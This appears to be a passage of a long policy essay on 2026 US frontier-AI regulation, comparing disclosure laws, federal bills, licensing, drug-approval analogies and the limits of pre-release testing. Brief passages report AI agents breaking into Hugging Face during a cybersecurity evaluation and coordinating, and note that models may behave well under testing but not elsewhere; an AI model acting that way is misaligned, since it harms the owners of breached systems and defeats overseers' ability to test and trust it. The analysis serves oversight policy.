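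Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of liberty. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who is more worried than they are about AI's risks and who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. They describe an "extraordinary" government intervention as one that restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A licensing law passed by a legislature would have the first two features but not the third. They do not rule out extraordinary interventions, but they want a stronger justification for them.

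They also fear that restrictions will grow. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government might have to control downloadable models, then online access, then the publication of research. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

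This case against licensing is much weaker in a fast takeoff, when even a few months' delay is valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think testing before release could give defenders a useful head start. Their worry about concentration is also less persuasive at the frontier, where only a handful of companies operate even without licensing.

### The Cato Institute's light-touch case

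The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, gives more weight to the harm regulation can do to innovation. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) argues that there are better ways to balance AI's risks than shutting down innovation. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) would limit new governance to clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, and to cases where legal uncertainty prevents important development.

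In an opinion article for the *Washington Examiner*, Cato analyst Juan Londono warns that a government that tightens its rules whenever a stronger model appears will have to keep tightening them, because stronger models will keep appearing. Londono also thinks rigid rules could stifle AI before people understand its benefits. This second argument is close to Gans's argument for learning through use, and both are weaker where harm is permanent.

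Some of Cato's advice is specific to American politics. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. In November, Londono observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any AI bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and saw this as an opportunity for modest legislation.

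In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics argues for restraint on economic grounds. It warns that a rule written before anyone knows how people will use a technology can forbid beneficial uses and miss harmful ones, which it calls "targeting errors". It adds that large companies can afford the legal costs more easily than small ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this caution, but they want a more active government. They call regulation versus innovation a false choice, and suggest taxing AI companies to help fund journalism and the arts. A government can follow much of the light-touch advice by not passing laws, but resilience requires it to spend money and build expertise.

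### The view in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation, STABL. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives accept the power but overlook the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Other people use the obstacles to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

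Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what this would involve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster without defeating its purpose. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, but they no longer sound content to let institutions adapt in their own time. They call for serious reforms and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

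The 2026 article also gives more attention to recursive self-improvement than the 2025 essay did. The essay covered it in a few sentences, predicting that AI would take over AI research gradually, with no single decisive moment. The article lists measuring progress towards it as the first item on the research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt most forecasts of explosive progress, because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first test.

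### AI inside the laboratory that built it

The argument is weakest for AI companies themselves, because they do not have to wait for their own technology to spread. Most of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital or a factory are much smaller for the company that built the model.

| What slows AI's spread | Effect on a laboratory's use of its own model |
|---|---|
| Turning a model into a product | Small, because staff can work with an unfinished tool |
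| Learning how to use it | Small, because the users include the people who built it |
| Reorganising work around it | Moderate, though managers have a strong incentive to do it quickly |
| Sector regulation and liability | Small until someone outside is harmed |
| Shortages of chips and slow experiments | Large, because more intelligence does not remove them |

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI systems making up the vast majority. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised similar plans for "AI organizations", in which a developer controls a large group of AI agents that work alongside ordinary organisations instead of inside them. They thought such arrangements would give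 AI the autonomy and resources that make it dangerous. If laboratories build them anyway, the expectation that AI will spread gradually, as cautious employers adopt it, no longer holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the guide, they add that a system cannot remove external limits by redesigning itself. O'Reilly reports that Narayanan has also said recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors argue that the slowest parts of research could slow overall progress.

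None of these replies deals with AI that stays inside the laboratory that built it. If internal use counts as deployment, deployment can be very fast, and if it does not, some risks arise before deployment. The replies work well for benefits such as new medicines, which have to pass through trials and hospitals, but less well for harms. Someone could steal a model's files, or a model could break into outside computers, even if no customer has adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

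Sector regulators would be poorly placed to notice such a danger, since they oversee products and services in their own industries. Liability would apply only after the harm. Resilience would still be valuable, because a well-defended power grid is harder to attack regardless of who built the attacking model, but the grid's defenders would need to know roughly what the laboratories had developed and when. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

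## Unknown speed: disclosure and revisable rules

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, and they want policies that would still help if they are wrong. Other writers think nobody can forecast how fast AI will progress or which dangers it will bring, so governments should gather information, hire experts and prepare legal powers now, but impose heavy restrictions only once the evidence supports them. The fullest statement of this view is Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on American and European AI policy.

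### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock assume that AI has a real chance of causing, within ten years, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good and harm it will cause, or how best to govern it. Their third assumption is that governments will eventually have to oversee it in some way, because it would have major military uses. The fourth is that agencies need years to build the expertise for that, so they cannot wait until the technology exists to start.

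Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market until a danger appears, because preparing to regulate takes a long time. A government that started only then might well regulate clumsily, hurting companies without protecting anyone. They also argue against immediate licensing or a ban, because of the uncertainty. Governments have a poor record of anticipating technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set rules for home taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. Laws are also hard to reverse, and Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the overall risk if authoritarian states continued the research.

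Many of their measures give governments information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details, such as internal test results, to a secure government office. Independent auditors would check whether each policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. The law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger, even if nobody had broken a law. Agencies would share what they learned with each other and with allied governments, and competition law would let AI companies exchange safety information.

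Other measures would build the government's capacity. CAISI, the US body that evaluates AI models, would get a permanent legal basis and more money. Agencies would set security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models, pay enough to hire AI experts, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Congress would override state AI laws only after deciding what federal rule should replace them.

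Winter and Bullock think all this would cost companies very little. About five companies would each have sent an email every few months under a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration and later abandoned. The "radical" part is the public spending. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money.

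The same reasoning could support a licensing law that had a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock resist that conclusion because they think losing innovation could also do enormous harm, since AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI's possible harms far exceed its possible benefits therefore has little reason to stop at preparation.

They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish companies it dislikes. Without those powers, officials could be well informed about a dangerous model and still have no quick way to stop it.

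### Rules that change without a new law

A legislature can begin with general principles and add detailed rules later. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe exactly how to test them. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and moving towards rules over time. For example, a law might at first require developers to protect their model files adequately. After inspecting the companies' methods for two years, the regulator could prescribe the best of them.

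Schuett and colleagues base this advice on explicit assumptions. They assume that risks are changing quickly and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate before they know enough to write a detailed rule. Someone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

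Principles take more resources to enforce than detailed rules, and regulators have the least expertise at the start. Schuett and colleagues therefore also want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. In a fast takeoff, a regulator might never get as far as writing detailed rules.

A legislature can also leave key definitions to an agency. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock argue that R1 would have made the threshold more or less obsolete within months. Changing it would have required a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated it much faster. Compute thresholds become outdated in a similar way.

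Delegation helps only with the decisions that a legislature delegates. The EU's AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk". But the AI Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them, and the office cannot change that. As a result, a company that modifies an existing model often cannot tell whether it has created a new one that brings separate legal duties.

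The drawback of an expiry date is that the law lapses if legislators cannot agree, which favours whoever would rather have no law.

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a stated event occurs. A law could provide that if a model can break into power-grid software without expert help, its developer must let only verified defenders use it and must protect the model's files against theft by foreign governments. The legislature decides on the safeguards in advance, so it does not have to write a rule after the event. People who disagree about takeoff speed may also find such a rule easier to accept, because a sceptic who thinks no model will gain that ability expects the rule to impose almost no burden.

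The rule fails if its test misses the capability, because the safeguard then never applies. It also fails if the trigger is so close to the level at which a model causes harm that the developer has no time to put the safeguard in place.

### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish information about each new frontier model, and report serious incidents. The law leaves most of a framework's content to the company. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), xAI complies with a barebones framework that describes its practices in general terms, although its founder, Elon Musk, often speaks about the existential risks of superintelligence. California has no realistic way to demand more from xAI under the current law.

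New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same disclosure duties but gives the state's financial regulator some power to add detail. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits by independent firms. The developer pays the auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set audit standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers as little trouble as possible.

### The federal drafts

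The Great American AI Act would create the rule-making powers that most of the state laws lack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These companies would publish frameworks and report incidents much as they do in California, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the documents. CAISI would receive $100 million a year, license auditors, and write rules on their conflicts of interest. Audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

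In exchange, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Bullock thinks courts would read this broadly, because the draft's definition of development includes training and pre-release testing. The override would almost certainly cover a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and until 2029 it would stop states from responding to new dangers during development. Bullock called the federal provisions the best yet proposed but judged the draft as a whole would do more harm than good.

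States would regain their powers when the three-year limit expires, which may be soon enough if takeoff is slow. But at METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double ten times in those three years. During that period, any new duty on developers beyond the agencies' delegated powers would need an act of Congress, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

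The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its duties would increase with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $5 billion would need a licensed auditor with access to their records at any time. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the main rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

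The official could also release companies from the Act by raising its coverage thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the agency could not extend the Act to a smaller developer whose cheaply trained model turned out to be dangerous. The bill's override of state law is closer to what Bullock wanted, since it applies only to disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The summary gives no end date for this override, though the draft's override had one.

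Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A day earlier, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before that November's midterm elections. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Some senators already wanted to go beyond disclosure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

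### OpenAI's blueprint

Two days before the Great American AI Act draft appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would turn the common parts of the three state laws into federal law and override state laws on the same risks, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline.

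OpenAI also wants CAISI to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and outside assessors to examine periodically how companies use powerful models internally. Tests before release can miss such internal use.

OpenAI would be subject to these rules, so it has an obvious interest in an evaluator that cannot block its products. Even so, mandatory government evaluation would go further than the state laws. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that shares the blueprint's title, focuses on the order of the steps. Congress could override state laws immediately, but the federal system would depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, so for some time neither the state nor the federal system might work. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and key terms such as "severe risk" are undefined.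 Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the US still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

| Law or proposal | Independent audits | Who can add detail |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | The legislature |
| RAISE Act | None | The state's financial regulator, within limits |
| SB 315 | Yes, under general professional standards | The legislature |
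| Great American AI Act draft | Twice a year, by licensed auditors | CAISI and the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly for large developers, with continuing assessment for the largest | A new Commerce Department official |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yearly, plus CAISI evaluation before release | CAISI, for assessment standards |

### The interval between signal and harm

Disclosure and revisable rules prevent harm only if the warning time is long enough and an agency acts within it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that serious harm comes three doublings after a dangerous capability appears. Suppose also that the capability appears just after an audit, so nobody notices it until the next one, and that the agency then takes six months to write a rule, roughly the FRONTIER Act's 180 days.

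| Doubling time | Yearly audit, then a new rule | Six-monthly audit, then a new rule | Six-monthly audit, with an if-then rule already in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months late | 1 month late | 5 months early |
| 7 months | 3 months early | 9 months early | 15 months early |
| 12 months | 18 months early | 24 months early | 30 months early |

At the fastest rate, only the rule written in advance takes effect in time. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the audit finds the capability, that companies comply at once, and that nobody delays the rule in court. But an auditor with continuous access might notice the danger months sooner. No audit schedule would be frequent enough for a sudden jump in capabilities.

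Whether the agency would act depends partly on politics. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system under the draft Great American AI Act, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Khan adds that an agency that keeps revising its standards is continually open to influence from the companies with the most technical knowledge. American law requires agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule, which helps protect them from that influence but slows them down. An if-then rule depends less on an official's willingness to act, but it commits the government to a safeguard that may no longer suit the danger.

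Officials may also act without powers prepared in advance. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock complains that the government improvised, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. The episode is good evidence for preparing powers in advance, but it also weakens the claim that governments without them will do nothing.

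### Is disclosure enough?

Critics object that disclosure without a duty to act only records the problem. A company could truthfully publish that its model helps attackers and then release it. Auditing a company against its own framework does not solve this, because a company with lax standards can still comply with them. The draft Great American AI Act would also have auditors judge whether the safeguards were adequate, but Bullock found no clear duty for the developer to improve inadequate ones. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum also asks whether transparency and audits will be enough when the risks are hard to anticipate. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that disclosure was no longer sufficient.

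Winter and Bullock would reply that disclosure gives later legislators the knowledge to write good rules, and that binding rules written early would have targeted the wrong risks. The home-taping law is a fair example of this, but SB 1047 is a less convincing one. Its cost threshold would have missed cheaply trained models, but the harms it addressed included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. About eighteen months after the governor vetoed it, Mythos Preview made AI hacking an urgent concern in Washington. The bill had identified a real danger but defined the models too rigidly. That is a reason to let an agency update the definition, but only a weak reason to postpone the bill's duties.

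A legislature can combine a binding duty with revisable details, and the FRONTIER Act partly does so. Large developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day if they did not follow their published frameworks, which would have to meet the agency's minimum requirements. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. But the summary lists no duty to fix safeguards that an auditor considers inadequate if the developer is following an acceptable framework and the danger is not yet imminent.

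## Fast but visible progress: testing and licensing

Disclosure laws leave the decision to release a model with the company that built it. Supporters of licensing want the government to make the final decision. They expect AI to improve too quickly for rules written after harm occurs, but they also expect tests to reveal each new model's dangerous abilities before the public can use it. If they are right on both points, a regulator can find the danger while the model is still on its developer's computers and block its release.

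### The case for approval before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, is an early statement of this view. It gives three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate after release. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable, because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread through theft, imitation or open release, and a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Release is therefore the last point at which anyone can easily contain a dangerous model.

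Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to report on their models, and give regulators the power to enforce the standards, perhaps by licensing the training or release of frontier models. At a minimum, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

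Under licensing, the rule is already in force when the warning sign appears, so a response takes only as long as a review. The public has no access to the model during the review. The main drawback is delay. The table shows by what factor the best models' time horizons would grow during one review if research continued at its usual pace.

| Length of review | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
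|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Even at the fastest rate of progress, users lose little from a 30-day review. After a year-long review at that rate, the public would receive a model with a tenth of the time horizon of the newest models in the laboratory. New medicines typically take seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so an AI regulator could require approval before release, as drug regulators do, but would have to work much faster.

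### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. Several proposals use training compute, although it is only a rough guide to danger. The alternative, testing directly for a dangerous ability, is closer to what the government cares about, but someone then has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

The law also has to specify what the tests look for. Amodei proposes that they cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Testers usually try to provoke the worst behaviour they can from a model, which is called red teaming. They need to give the model good tools and try to defeat its safeguards, since a determined attacker will do the same. A government laboratory can use classified knowledge of weapons in these tests, while private evaluators may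 find it easier to hire AI specialists.

Someone must then compare the results with a standard. One option is to weigh benefits against risks, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. It would pass if the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, because the expected damage would be $10 billion, but fail if the chance were one in 400, which would raise the expected damage to $25 billion. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities. A fixed limit, such as a ban on releasing any model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, is easier to test but doesn't account for the model's benefits.

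The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Under licensing, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so a model with unclear results stays off the market. If developers can release models unless the government blocks them, officials have to show that the model is too dangerous, so a model with unclear results can be released. Fast progress makes unclear results more likely because testers have less time to study each model.

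After approval, the regulator has to collect incident reports and be able to change the licence's conditions or withdraw the licence. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers but does little about one that anyone can download, so the initial approval of an open-weight model is close to final.

### What drug approval depends on

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of a licensing authority. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how well the agency's methods would transfer to AI. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

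The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company that needs approval runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge their next product. AI developers probably have a similar incentive, since a frontier model can fall behind its rivals within months.

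Other features of drug regulation are harder to reproduce:

| What approval depends on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model whose risks change with further training or new tools |
| Identifiable companies | Developers register their products and trials | A few well-known developers, but many other companies that adapt and deploy their models |
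| Tests that measure risk | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | Possible harms that nobody has seen before |
| Visible testing and development | Trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Work that a company can do in private, although large training runs need large data centres |

Measuring risk is probably the most serious of these difficulties. A drug trial can estimate how often a known side effect occurs, but testers of a frontier model may be unable to list what could go wrong, let alone estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to bank stress tests from before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well in tests without making it behave well elsewhere.

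Supervision also needs people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises after approval. A study of drugs approved in 2008, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies after five years.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing. A small number of companies and very expensive training runs would make frontier AI easier to supervise, and governments can learn from other kinds of regulation before requiring approval. But the FDA's standards developed alongside decades of progress in pharmacology and clinical trials. If AI progress is fast, a regulator may have to start refusing licences before its tests are reliable enough to justify those decisions.

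### The voluntary framework that may not be voluntary

The United States had no licensing law for AI in 2026, but the federal government began to influence when companies could release their models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

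The order expressly creates no power to require a licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need just this kind of government test for dangerous capabilities.

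The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 came ten days after the order. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not think this process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

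Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to a licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The GPT-5.6 episode supports this view, since a developer waited for the government's agreement although no law required it to. Export controls had just shown what could happen to a company that did not cooperate.

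Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited preview and the report of its approval, a much shorter delay than critics of licensing usually fear. But RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. That risk is more serious when a restriction has no end date.

The larger weakness was secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described a White House meeting in early August that was meant to end confusion about the rules. But the administration did not publish its framework, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Developers cannot design a model to meet a standard they have not seen, and outside researchers cannot tell whether the tests are any good.

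Secret standards also make favouritism easier. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor that the president's family has invested in. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation to bind future administrations as well as this one.

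### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

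The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. In the letter (ARI, 2026), they asked for independent audits and mandatory government standards.

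The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also promised to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. At METR's estimated rate of progress, time horizons will grow by about 80 percent between the signing of the accord and the deadline for hiring an auditor.

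The accord's controls begin during training, so in one respect it goes further than a licence for public release. Its weakness is that nobody outside the company can stop a model if the controls fail.

### Proposals with legal force

In June 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Models above a compute threshold would need independent testing in the four areas listed earlier, by either a government agency or private evaluators authorised by the government. The government could block or reverse a model's deployment only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

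Amodei ties this proposal to the current stage of AI, comparing today's frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He thinks later models may be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules. He also thinks early government action is already at least a year behind AI's progress, but he does not want to impose the stricter rules until the danger is clearer.

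Anthropic's lobbying may have been less ambitious. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. According to Stan, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

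Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) also supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime that would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. It calls MONITOR and the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest AI bills so far.

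The July version of the FRONTIER Act left the release decision with the developer unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI objected that this would let companies with a strong commercial reason to release a model judge whether its benefits justified the danger. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that, like MONITOR, it would now create a federal evaluation system and a power to block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. They add that it remains the least prescriptive of the main bills.

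| System or proposal | Who tests the model | Who decides on its release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer, on paper |
| White House accord | The company and its external auditor | The developer |
| Amodei's proposal | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| September Senate draft | Still in dispute | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
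| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The developer, unless there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | A system run by a new Commerce Department regulator | The government, before release |

A government can require testing without requiring a licence. A 2025 Senate bill would bar companies from deploying the largest models unless they took part in federal tests, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Such a bill ensures that the government gets information, but a developer that complied fully might still be free to release a model that did badly in the tests.

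Any of these systems would need enough staff to meet its deadlines. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work that the July bill would give a single new office, including writing rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing incident reports. An understaffed office delays safe models if it has to approve every model, and lets dangerous ones through if models are approved automatically when the deadline passes.

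### Constitutional questions

A president probably cannot create a compulsory licensing system alone. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise major new regulatory powers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that AI licensing would need new legislation. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute.

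Even with a statute, developers could argue that licensing violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Requiring permission to publish is a prior restraint, and American courts are very suspicious of those. In the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to share encryption software. A federal district court accepted that the software was a form of speech, but an appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine instead of a human reader. The case left no binding precedent.

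Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They expect courts to allow licensing of releases even if models receive some protection, as long as the procedure is fair to applicants. In other licensing cases, courts have looked for prompt decisions and quick access to a judge.

Rules that keep AI research secret would face a much harder legal test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Licensing is therefore easier to defend in court when the danger comes from a finished model than when it comes from an idea that would help others build one.

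Mark and Scher consider slow rule-making the largest legal obstacle to licensing. Public consultation can take so long that the tests are out of date by the time the rules are final. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the deadlines, appeal rights and types of risk in the statute and leaving the test methods to the agency. Conner would also require disclosure of any restriction on a model and perhaps let Congress overturn the restriction.

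### What tests can miss

Licensing works only if testers find the danger before the review ends. Some abilities appear only after users connect a model to new tools or discover better ways to instruct it, and a 30-day review by a small team cannot reproduce months of experiments by millions of people.

Faster progress also gives the tests more chances to fail. If they detect 90 percent of dangerous models and each result is independent of the others, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten dangerous models will pass. Those ten models might arrive within a year in a fast takeoff, rather than over a decade in a slow one, leaving less time to improve the tests after a mistake. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a blind spot that hides the danger in one model may hide it in the next.

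Testing models one at a time can miss what they do together. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan notes that OpenAI later described how the agents had coordinated. A regulator that tested a single agent might have had no reason to expect this coordination.

### When models change every week

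A licence has to apply to a particular version of a model, but developers can update their models continually. If every version needed a 30-day review and a company produced a new one each week, four or five versions would be under review at any time. The public would always be using a model at least a month old, with its old security flaws.

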